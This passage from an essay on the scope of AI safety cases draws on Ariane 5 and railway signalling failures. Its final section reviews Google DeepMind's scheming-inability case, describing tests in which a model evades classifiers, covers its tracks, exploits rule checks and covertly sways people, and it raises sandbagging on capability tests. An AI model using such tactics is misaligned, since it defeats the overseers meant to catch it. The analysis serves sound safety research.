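# The scope of AI safety cases: when a narrow argument cannot support a deployment decision

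## What a safety case claims and what limits it

A safety case is an argument, set out in steps and backed by evidence, for the claim that people can safely use a particular system for a specified purpose and in a specified setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations need a regulator to accept their safety case before they receive a licence. More recently, some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have started to write safety cases, or similar documents, about whether a model is safe to release or use internally.

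The conclusion of a safety case holds only for the system, harms, threats, setting and period it covers, which together make up its scope. The deployment decision usually has a wider scope, because a company that releases a model takes on every risk of the release, including those the safety case leaves out. A sound argument about some of the risks can therefore leave decision-makers with little idea of the total risk.

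### The parts of the argument

In an invented example, a village council has to decide whether to open a frozen pond for skating. The clerk's top-level claim, the single conclusion that the whole case exists to support, is that people can skate inside the roped area on Saturday without falling through the ice. She supports it with two sub-claims, that the ice inside the rope is thick enough for a crowd and that skaters will stay inside the rope. Her evidence for the thickness is six holes she drilled on Friday afternoon, each through at least fifteen centimetres of ice. Her evidence that skaters will stay inside the rope is a pair of stewards who kept order last winter. She also assumes, without evidence, that the air will stay below freezing until the skaters go home. Then a neighbour mentions that a warm spring comes up near the reeds, where nobody drilled. The spring is a defeater, which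 is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. The clerk must either answer it or accept it as remaining risk. She should answer this one, because the claim about thickness is load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion fails if the claim does.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules for the notation that is standard in Britain. It defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a claim applies to the entire argument below that claim without being repeated. This keeps diagrams readable, but a reader who goes straight to the test results can miss the condition that makes them relevant. The standard also states that a claim can be true only in a specified context, and that drawing an argument neatly does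 not make it true.

A defeater can challenge any part of the structure. In a vocabulary for these diagrams from the research institute fortiss, that includes the context and assumptions as well as the claims and evidence. Some defeaters will remain despite every attempt to remove them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that, for safety-critical systems, each remaining defeater should be treated as a residual doubt whose risk somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted, which takes more than a list of limitations at the end of a report.

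### Where the practice came from

Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with rules-based regulation in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where firms traditionally showed that a plant was safe by showing that its design followed specific rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a firm could follow the rules without working out how its own system might fail. Under the safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), still uses a definition that ends "safe for a given application in a given environment". Critics of the approach say it creates false assurance because adequate cases are so hard to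 write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works, though most practitioners believe it does.

Safety cases for AI date from 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sets out a six-step procedure that a developer might use to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy and where. It then turns "no catastrophe" into a list of specific outcomes that must not happen, such as a model copying itself off the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the model. Finally, it divides the whole into smaller subsystems, assesses what each could do alone, and then assesses what they could do together.

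In October, Buhl and colleagues divided the safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", often as a maximum probability of a given harm. Making scope a separate component is useful because the writer must then list which later changes to the model or its users the argument still covers.

Developers took an interest in safety cases early. *Safety cases at AISI*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024, noted that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its rules for more dangerous future models, and that Google DeepMind had made a safety case, tested by people trying to break it, one of its levels of protection. By March 2026, safety cases had appeared in the policies of leading developers and in international research agendas, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Basic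 questions remain open, though. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists among them how to specify the top-level claim of a frontier AI safety case.

### What fixes the scope

Nearly every phrase in a top-level claim limits it. Here is an invented claim about an invented coding assistant, M:

> For the next three months, our engineers will use M with a code editor and no internet access, and will review every change. Under these conditions, M will not cause more than $1 billion in damage through its own misaligned actions.

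Misaligned actions are those in which a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend and would reject.

The sentence doesn't name a decision, although somebody presumably wrote it to support one. It is relevant to whether M may start helping the company's engineers, but much less relevant to whether the company should sell M. A developer can also change the decision to fit the argument it is able to make. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the researchers played RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent to write its product code, but the researchers could not make a case for deploying the agent as first proposed. They added controls, widened the system boundary, and replaced the decision to deploy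 the agent with a decision to invest in further controls and evidence and decide about deployment later. The new decision is less critical, and a much weaker argument can support it. The risk is that someone later treats the approval to invest as an approval to deploy.

The claim would also be far harder to defend if the harm threshold were $10 million instead of $1 billion, because a single bad change to a payments system might cost that much. Evidence that M cannot hide a long campaign of sabotage does little to rule out one bad change. RobotCorp met this problem when it tried to build on an argument that Google DeepMind had published about its own internal use of a model. That argument concerned severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean losses above $1 billion, and many customers would find far smaller losses unacceptable.

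The tolerated probability can vary even more than the harm. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over a deployment period as an example of a threshold for catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues give the example of one in ten million per year for an event that kills a thousand people or more. For a one-year deployment, the second threshold is ten thousand times stricter, for harms of roughly the same order. Neither group recommends its example figure, but a claim that a model is "safe enough" could mean either.

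M could be the trained network alone, or the network with its editor, a memory that lasts between sessions and a filter that blocks dangerous output. If the claim drops "and no internet access", M gains routes to harm that tests without a connection would never have revealed. If the claim adds "behind an output filter", M may well become safer, but the claim then depends on the filter. Tests of the bare model therefore set neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk of the product. Clymer and colleagues prefer to argue about the "macrosystem", which includes all the running copies of the models, the ordinary software around them and the people who check flagged outputs. This brings in failures that belong to no single part. For example, a second model that monitors the first may have learned from similar data and so make the same mistakes at the same time.

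The deployment setting covers who uses the system, for what, with which access and under which safeguards. Deleting "and review every change" from the claim about M might matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the kind of argument underneath. Clymer and colleagues explain the kinds with a robber and a diamond:

- An inability argument holds that the robber cannot steal the diamond under any realistic conditions, because he is an infant who cannot walk.
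- A control argument holds that he could, but is in jail.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that he is free and able, and firmly committed to the law.
- A deference argument rests on the word of a security manager whose judgement has earned trust.

A safety argument based on a model's inability to cause harm holds in any setting, while one based on containment holds only where the containment is in place. Barrett and colleagues point out that a customer acquires the model without the oversight that made the developer's claim hold. Both 2024 papers predict that inability arguments will stop working as models become more capable. If they are right, safety cases will depend increasingly on claims about the setting, and will be harder to apply in new settings than the early ones were.

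The phrase "through its own misaligned actions" limits the claim's threat model, the description of who or what could cause harm, by which routes and with what abilities. It excludes harm from a thief who steals M, an employee who asks M to help with a fraud, and an unintentional error by an aligned model. Even without such a phrase, the threat model may omit threats by accident. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard gives "all credible hazards have been identified" as an example of an assumption, and many real arguments rely on it.

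Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice, and Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which proposed "risk cases" in place of safety cases. They recommend that outside experts write a risk case against the system and that the evaluator read it alongside the safety case, as in a trial. This seems a good way to catch threats the developer forgot. It helps less with threats the developer has openly set aside, because everyone already knows the safety case omits them and the evaluator needs to find out whether anyone has addressed them.

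The last limit is time, because a claim made "until further notice" rather than "for the next three months" has to remain true with new tools, new users and new versions of M. Barrett and colleagues limited RobotCorp's case to three months, and added that if the model moves up a version, say from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the agent may not merge code until the team has validated it again. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that expires by event as well. It includes a margin for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent) and another for some additional training, and the developer must write a new case once either is used up. A date is easier to check, but a trigger follows changes in risk more closely, provided that someone is watching for it.

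A narrow safety case can be useful because a precise claim about a small area is worth more than a vague one about everything. Nobody can examine every use of a general-purpose model, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to argue for the safety of particular applications instead of general release. The difficulty is in justifying a deployment decision with such a narrow claim.

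### From the risk in the argument to the risk in the decision

Suppose that the argument is good as far as it goes. It shows that a harm, H, is unlikely as long as the assumptions, A, hold. In symbols, it gives P(H|A), the probability of H given A. The people who decide need P(H), with no condition attached, and the two are linked by a basic rule of probability:

P(H) = P(H|A) P(A) + P(H|not A) P(not A)

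The first product is the risk if all the argument's assumptions hold, and the second is the risk if any of them fails. The argument contains no information about the second risk.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied this rule to scientific reports on possible catastrophes, including the worry that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider might threaten humanity. In that paper, A means that the whole argument is sound, which covers more than a list of assumptions. For example, a report might put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The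 same applies to a report that calls a disaster impossible, because the probability can be zero if the argument is sound and still be well above zero overall.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a risk estimate. But when the reported figure is close to zero, doubt pushes the estimate up because nearly every alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues also point out that the correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. It might turn 10% into 10.001%, which wouldn't change anyone's decision.

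AI safety cases can fall between those extremes, as some invented numbers show. Let a developer argue that the chance of a certain catastrophe during a deployment is 0.1% if its assumptions hold. Put the chance that they fail at 5%, which is roughly what five independent assumptions give if each has a 1% chance of failing. If they do fail, let the chance of catastrophe be 4%. Then

P(H) = 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.00295

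or about 0.3%. This is three times the figure in the argument, and two-thirds of it comes from the cases in which an assumption fails. A company with a tolerance of 1% would still be comfortable.

Suppose the argument left out three threats, such as theft of the model, misuse by customers and plain error, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing the same catastrophe in the same period. The chance that at least one of them does so can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the upper bound on the total risk rises by 1.5 points to about 1.8%. The 0.1% from the argument alone seemed to be only a tenth of the tolerance, but with the omitted threats counted, these figures can't show that the deployment meets the tolerance.

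The sum is an upper bound on the risk. The true figure could be as low as 0.5% if the threats overlap so heavily that the same circumstances set off all of them, and it is very close to 1.8% if they are independent. The risk may therefore be below 1%, but the argument gives no grounds for claiming that it is.

In this example, further work would help more on the omitted threats than on the existing argument. Even if the developer improved its argument until the risk under the stated assumptions fell to zero, the bound would drop only from 1.8% to 1.7%. Showing that each omitted threat carries a risk of at most 0.2% would bring the total down to about 0.9%, which is within the tolerance. The company can therefore decide without a full safety case for every threat, but it needs a defensible figure for each one, or a reason to think the figure is small, and calling a threat "out of scope" provides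 neither.

Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values for the chance of a flaw, and for the risk if there is one, are mostly unattainable, but they argue that crude values are enough to change how one sees the result. For a new kind of model, the values may be little better than guesses. The addition also works only if all the threats lead to the same harm. If the argument concerns billion-dollar disasters and the company also cares about ten-million-dollar ones, it must add up the risks of the smaller harm separately.

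### How argument and decision come apart

A safety case can fail because its claim is broader than its evidence. If the clerk drills all her holes at the north end and then writes that "the pond" is safe, she has no evidence for the south end. A developer makes the same mistake when it tests a model on short tasks with one set of tools and concludes that the model cannot cause severe harm in any deployment. Outside reviewers made a criticism of this kind about Google DeepMind's argument. The mistake doesn't show up in the formula, because the 0.1% is entered as though it applied to the whole claim, although the tests support it for only part. The developer can gather more evidence or narrow the claim, and narrowing it is usually quicker.

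The claim may instead fit its evidence but be narrower than the decision. Suppose the clerk has shown that skaters are safe, and the council lets a chestnut seller drive his van onto the ice. Her case contains no mistake, but the council was wrong to use it for a question it did not cover. The three omitted threats in the worked example are a fault of this kind. The council could commission a second argument, about vans, or limit the decision to skaters.

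Limits like these need to be managed. The ASEMS guidance tells defence projects that go ahead with caveats to ask how to tell the people who need to know about a limit, how to enforce it, whether it creates hazards of its own, and whether several limits might interact badly. An AI developer that approves a model "for internal use only" or "with monitoring" could usefully ask the same questions.

A safety case that supports a decision at first can stop supporting it when conditions change. On Saturday morning, the evidence supports the claim and the claim covers the decision. The air warms at noon, and by three o'clock the setting no longer matches the assumptions, so A in the worked example has failed. The relevant risk from the threats inside the scope rises from 0.3% to P(H|not A), which is 4%. That is four times the tolerance, even before counting the omitted threats. Because the document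 has not changed, this fault is hard to notice without checking the pond. Clymer and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to revoke approval if new evidence invalidates it.

All of these differ from an argument that is wrong within its scope. Suppose the clerk misread her ruler. The skaters come on Saturday and keep inside the rope, and the air stays cold, but the ice breaks. A second measurement would have saved them, but redrawing the claim or restricting the decision would not. Science has plenty of such errors. Ord and colleagues mention five prominent papers on protein structures, retracted because a data-processing mistake had produced mirror images of the real structures. The papers were wrong about the same molecules they set out to describe. The corresponding worry in AI is that a capable model might deliberately do badly on a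 test of dangerous abilities, so that an inability argument fails even for the model and setting it describes.

The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. Better tests of M's skill at hiding sabotage provide no evidence about the risk from a thief, and a bad test is still bad even if the list of threats is complete. Ord and colleagues use a wider A, which is false if a test is bad or an assumption fails. That is a reason to set P(not A) higher than the stated assumptions alone would suggest.

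## Ariane 5 and railway signalling: evidence reused in new conditions

Engineers often reuse equipment that has worked well elsewhere, and they usually want to reuse the evidence that it is safe. That evidence comes from the old conditions, so somebody has to check that it still applies in the new ones. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because nobody checked this. Europe's railways have a formal procedure that requires such a check, and an incident in Wales in 2017 gives some idea of how effective the procedure is.

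### The loss of Ariane 501

Ariane 5, a new European launcher, first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a case study in system engineering, puts the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, and the delay to the programme at a year. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the accident to one number conversion in guidance software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

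The rocket measured its orientation and movement with two inertial reference systems, each a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. One was active, and the other ran as a backup with identical hardware and software. Before launch, each unit aligned itself by working out which way was down and which way was north while the rocket stood still. The alignment calculation had no use after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.

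This was left over from Ariane 4. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in the last few seconds, a normal realignment took 45 minutes or more, which could use up a short launch window. Letting the calculation run for 50 seconds gave the ground equipment time to take back control, so the countdown could restart quickly. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The inquiry board presumed that the developers thought it unwise to change something that worked.

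The calculation produced a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software held it as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On 4 June the horizontal bias was too large to fit.

| Seconds after the command to ignite the main engine | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −3 | The units enter flight mode and the 50-second alignment period begins |
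| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The conversion fails in the spare unit, and its computer shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The same thing happens in the active unit |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 | The alignment calculation would have stopped |

After shutting down, the active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

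### A justification that held for one rocket

The engineers had analysed every operation that might cause this kind of failure and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the computer. They justified the omission by arguing that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

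For Ariane 4 they were right, because the horizontal bias cannot reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, and the margin is adequate. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and follows a different path, on which horizontal speed builds up five times as fast, so the old margin wasn't enough.

The conclusion about Ariane 4 was better than the reasoning behind it, though. Lions and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off. The source code did not refer directly to the justification. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to it, but among so many documents it was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". An Ariane 5 engineer who opened the code would have found four protected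 variables and three unprotected ones, but nothing to show that the difference depended on how quickly an Ariane 4 picks up speed.

The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the guidance unit. Engineers rigorously tested the unit's resistance to the physical environment, in some tests under harsher conditions than Ariane 5 required, but never tested it against an Ariane 5 trajectory. They could have done so on the ground by feeding in simulated acceleration signals while a turntable rotated the unit. According to the board, this test would have revealed the failure.

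Simulations of the complete flight control system gave the project another chance to find the fault. The project originally planned to include the real guidance units, but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. It did so because the test electronics could not match the precision of the real sensors, engineers could simulate some failures only with a model, and the unit ran in one-millisecond steps while the simulator ran in six-millisecond steps. The project also considered the unit fully qualified by separate tests. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that those tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5.

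The equipment tests left out the Ariane 5 trajectory because the specification did, and engineers then left the unit out of the system tests because it had passed the equipment tests. Each decision was defensible given the one before it, but none required anyone to check whether the original justification held for Ariane 5. When engineers ran the guidance software on the real trajectory after the accident, it failed in the same way.

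The reused justification was not the only cause of the failure. The specification required a guidance computer to shut down after any error. That works for random hardware faults, because the spare can take over, but not for a design error that the spare shares. The board thought the computers could have kept sending their best estimates instead. In the earlier formula, the shutdown rule made P(H|not A), the risk if the assumption fails, close to one.

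The board wanted to require a "declaration of limitation" for every mission-critical device, listing the restrictions on use that follow from how it was built. It believed that such a declaration for the guidance unit would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. The board also told the project to search the flight software for implicit assumptions, include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and give justification documents the same attention as code.

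### Conditions that travel with the equipment

Suppliers of electronic railway signalling in Europe have to write declarations of this kind under the standard EN 50129. The details here come from the 2018 edition, which the Dutch standards body NEN issued as *EN 50129:2018* (2018). A new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), replaced it in May 2026 but keeps the same kinds of safety case and the clause on conditions.

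The standard divides safety cases into three layers. A generic product safety case covers a reusable component, such as a computer platform, without assuming any particular application. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as that platform set up to control trains on one country's older lines. A specific application safety case covers one installation. A railway can accept either kind of generic case based largely on an existing independent assessment, but a specific application always needs its own.

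A supplier who writes a generic safety case doesn't know exactly where the equipment will be used, so the supplier has to make assumptions and turn them into safety-related application conditions that the next user must meet. The next safety case up must address every condition in the cases below it, either with evidence that the new system meets the condition or by passing it on to the next user. The conclusion must also be conditional, stating that the system is adequately safe "subject to compliance with the specified application conditions".

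Each condition needs at least one linked hazard and an identified receiver, and the receiver must be able to understand it without reading other documents. Under these rules, the Ariane guidance unit might have come with an entry like this invented one:

To prevent both guidance computers from shutting down in flight, the horizontal bias must stay within the range of a 16-bit integer from lift-off until alignment stops, about 40 seconds later. The team that designs the rocket's trajectory should receive this condition. Running the computers' software on the planned trajectory would verify that it holds.

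To close this entry, the Ariane 5 team would have had to run the test or explain why they had not, even though Ariane 4 had flown successfully.

A real condition comes from Denmark, where trains with the new European control system also have to run on lines with an older Danish one. On the older lines, transponders between the rails, called balises, send information to passing trains, and an add-on module lets the new onboard equipment use it. The module consists of standard parts from a Siemens computer platform, according to the *Safety Assessment Report for the DK-STM Cubicle* by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that assessed it. Noergaard (2017), *Application rules document*, gives the rules for using the module.

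After the train's main computer orders the module to get ready, the module takes two seconds to switch on its antenna. If a train enters the older area at 200 km/h and reaches a balise within those two seconds, it misses the information. The module's designers cannot prevent this, because they don't decide where the balises go. So in the generic application they set the condition that the first balise must be more than 110 metres beyond the point where the train changes systems. (A train at 200 km/h travels 111 metres in two seconds, so the rule is about a metre short.) They assign this condition to the track engineers of Banedanmark, which manages the Danish rail network, and in the specific application those engineers have to make sure that each changeover point on the line meets it. A separate rule requires a field test after installation at speeds of up to 200 km/h, roughly the kind of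 test that Ariane 5's guidance unit never had.

That condition comes from the middle layer, but others come from the platform below. For example, the platform keeps its safety rating only if the module never stays in one of its operating states for more than 48 hours continuously. The designers met this condition in the module's software and put the calculations in the generic application safety case, so the railway doesn't need to do anything to meet it.

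The 110-metre rule includes the speed and delay used to calculate the distance. If Denmark ever runs trains at 250 km/h on these lines, an engineer can see that 110 metres is too short and that about 139 metres is needed. The standard also requires the railway to assess how every proposed change would affect safety. The Ariane 5 developers had no such derivation and were not required to make such assessments.

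The independent assessors could therefore give only conditional support. In *Safety Assessment Report for the STM-DK Generic Application version 03.00.13*, Lyngby and Johansen (2021) saw no reason not to approve the module for use, provided that each later installation meets the rules.

This takes a lot of work. Noergaard's document contains more than fifty rules for a single module, including the altitude at which it may operate and the size of its fuses. *Safety-related Application Conditions* (Bitsch and Gough, 2012) describes such conditions at the signalling supplier Thales as a difficult balance between safety and effort. It also explains that the conditions matter more as railways combine modules from different suppliers, since somebody has to define where one supplier's responsibility for safety ends. EN 50129 warns against conditions that are incomplete, unclear or impossible to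 apply, conditions that a better design would have made unnecessary, and conditions that people wrongly believe they have met.

### The Cambrian line, October 2017

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast. In 2011 they became the British pilot for a European signalling system that needs no trackside signals. A computer at Machynlleth, called the radio block centre, radios each train how far it may go and how fast, and the driver sees this on a screen. The account below of what went wrong on the line in October 2017 follows the report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

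Late on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself, which it did ten or twelve times a year as a safe response to unexpected events. The restart wiped its record of temporary speed restrictions. A separate server, known as GEST, should have sent the restrictions again, but the part of its software that did this had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. RAIB could not be certain, because staff overwrote the logs while restoring the service. The same part of the software updated the screen where signallers checked the restrictions, so the screen kept showing the old information, with a green flag for every restriction, and the signallers let the trains run.

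Three trains passed over the line the next morning without any driver reporting a problem. The fourth approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, through a 30 km/h restriction meant to give people time to see a train coming. There was no accident, and the driver reported a fault with his display.

Speed information had to meet the highest of four safety levels, which allows roughly one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST to only the second level. To reach the highest level, it relied on signallers to compare the screen with a printed list after each restart. This check works only if the screen gets its information by a different route from the one that loads the restrictions, and nobody had put that in the requirements. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software specification, and a team in Spain wrote the code. RAIB thinks the Spanish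 team probably didn't know that the routes had to be separate.

GEST reused code from a Spanish high-speed line, which Ansaldo adapted for both the Cambrian lines and a new high-speed line in eastern France. EN 50129, then in its 2003 edition, called for a generic product safety case, but GEST didn't have one. Ansaldo instead wrote a safety report asserting that the French version met its requirements and that the changes for Wales kept it safe, without mentioning that the French design was unfinished.

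The French project later moved the speed restrictions into memory that survives a restart, so that track maintenance staff would not have to check them each time. The change incidentally removed the hazard. Ansaldo could have done the same in Wales but saw no need because the signallers were checking the screen.

Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, raised an observation in its most serious category because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version of GEST. Ansaldo replied that no product safety case existed because the French railway company SNCF had not required one, and sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French system. SNCF had raised five issues about GEST, all of which had been closed. The assessor accepted this and closed its observation, even though the French system was not yet in service and its design could still change.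 If the assessor had left the observation open, Network Rail's review panel would have had a better chance of seeing that the project had departed from the standard process.

The missing safety case plays a smaller part in RAIB's account than a comparison with Ariane 5 might suggest. RAIB lists six causal factors, most of which concern the design: the failed upload, the misleading screen, the memory that lost its data, the safety level that the system did not reach, and the lack of protection against a corrupted database. The sixth is that nobody found or fixed the underlying weakness before the system went into service. The missing product safety case is one of four reasons RAIB gives for that, along with poorly defined software requirements, a hazard analysis that overlooked this failure, and inadequate validation.

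RAIB says that a rigorous product safety case process "would probably have exposed the shortcomings in the software design", and it uses "probable" to mean highly likely. Hitachi, which now owns the supplier, Ansaldo, told the investigators that nobody could have written a product safety case for GEST because it runs on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB still concluded that the documents Ansaldo wrote were not an adequate substitute.

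Unlike the Ariane fault, the Cambrian fault did not depend on the move to new conditions. When Network Rail approved the Cambrian system, the French design also used memory that lost its data in a restart, so it presumably had the same weakness. The safety documents covered the hazard by requiring that the restrictions on the signallers' screen always match those in the radio block centre. They named a test to verify this, but the test did not check what would happen if the software failed. This was mostly an error within the scope of the argument. The project then missed a good chance to catch it because people relied on a review of somebody else's system.

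### What conditions leave to the operator

A written condition gives a named person the job of checking an assumption. That might well have been enough for Ariane 5, because the limit was a known number and the test was feasible. But a list of conditions can include only the limits that somebody has found. On the Cambrian line, Ansaldo didn't realise that the upload and the screen depended on the same piece of software, so it could not have warned anyone. The stronger argument for a product safety case is that writing one might have led Ansaldo to discover this dependency.

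The operator must also be able to judge whether the evidence for each condition is good enough. RAIB thought that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to review GEST's detailed requirements rigorously. Network Rail had hired specialists and set up review groups, but it had not asked the groups or the independent assessor to examine those requirements critically. RAIB recommended a mandatory procedure for Network Rail's role as a client, including what to do when a project relies on a system that others have already accepted. It also reminded assessors to find out what someone else's review covered, and how thorough it was, before accepting its conclusions. An AI developer that sets conditions for extending an argument to later models, as Anthropic did in 2025, faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether a new model meets them.

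Conditions that depend on people carrying out a routine are the weakest. The Machynlleth signallers followed their established process after the restart, and it gave them false reassurance. After the incident, Network Rail introduced a stricter routine in which staff trigger a second restart and confirm the restrictions with a separate data logger, which is at least an independent source of information. RAIB still recommended a technical solution that would make the routine unnecessary, as the change of memory had done in France. More than six years after the trains ran without their speed limits, Stewart (2024), of the rail regulator, told RAIB that the regulator had closed that recommendation.

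## Google DeepMind's scheming argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The paper includes a safety case about scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most advanced model, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. They had no standard comparable to the railway standard EN 50129, which requires suppliers to write down the conditions under which their equipment is safe.

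In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found the argument unusually explicit, but they also found important gaps in it as a basis for a deployment decision, mostly concerning scope. When the review appeared, Google had already repeated the argument in a report on the release of a newer model.

### An argument that assumes the model is misaligned

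It is very hard to prove that a model is aligned. Phuong and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the model is misaligned and asking how much harm it could do. Their argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about oneself and one's surroundings, such as which file controls one's settings. If both steps of the argument hold, the model cannot cause severe harm, however bad its aims are.

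The second step requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, but Phuong and colleagues tested for both, so the argument has a backup if one set of tests is misleading. The backup is less useful if the same fault can affect both sets, as happened with Ariane 5's two guidance computers. Suppose each set has a 10% chance of giving a false assurance. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sets mislead is 1%. If half of each 10% comes from a shared cause, such as a model that deliberately does badly on every test of dangerous abilities, the chance is a little over 5%.

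The first step also needs evidence, and for situational awareness Phuong and colleagues cited expert consensus. Barrett and colleagues read the cited works and found that they support the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. None of the works gives a minimum level of awareness needed for severe harm. One also describes alignment failures that require no awareness, such as a model that learns to collect reward in ways its developers did not want.

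The argument about stealth relies on a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company. To succeed under comparable oversight, an AI would therefore need to be as stealthy as those people. The three routes to harm they considered were sabotage of the company's code, research, and decisions.

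This comparison assumes that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, that companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch staff, and that AI agents resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. It also makes the argument harder to classify, because a pure inability argument would hold in any setting, while here the stealth a model needs depends on how well people are watching it. If a company halved its code review, the same model might be stealthy enough to evade oversight, so the conclusion depends on the setting, much as a control argument's does.

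### Sixteen tests

Five of the tests measure stealth by giving the model a devious objective that it must achieve without raising suspicion. In Strategic Rule Breaking, the model handles customer support tickets and can finish them faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. A model scores best if it works out how the checks operate and exploits them. In Cover Your Tracks, the model has to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it, and alter or delete the evidence. Classifier Evasion asks the model to produce prohibited content in wording that a monitoring system will miss. Decision Sabotage tests whether the model can push a person towards a bad decision undetected. The fifth test is Oversight Pattern.

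The other eleven tests measure situational awareness. The model works as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to configuration files and sometimes to its own code. In Max Tokens, for example, the task requires a long answer, but a setting severely limits how much the agent can write at a time. To succeed, the agent must notice the limit and change its own configuration.

The safety case requires the model to do worse than people on the stealth tasks and to have a pass rate below a threshold on the situational awareness tasks. The paper calls its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and warns readers to take the human scores "with a pinch of salt" because they come from very few people.

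Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the situational awareness tests and did poorly on the hardest stealth tests. On the Decision Sabotage test, however, the models in the study swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. Phuong and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both situational awareness and stealth at the levels that mattered.

Phuong and colleagues acknowledged several ways their argument could fail. A model might need little stealth if it had some other superhuman skill, such as writing code too complex for reviewers to follow. It might act faster than its overseers or have many more chances to do harm than an employee does. Developers might review AI work less carefully than human work because there is so much of it and careful review is expensive. The tests might be too difficult or too specific to reveal a real ability. Better scaffolding might bring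 out more ability later, and a model might be hiding abilities it already has. Barrett and colleagues later listed twenty defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), ten of which Phuong and colleagues had already raised.

Even so, Phuong and colleagues expected the safety case to hold in the near future. Raising a defeater in public is useful, but it does not reduce the risk. They did not estimate these risks or explain why they were acceptable.

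### How the reviewers worked

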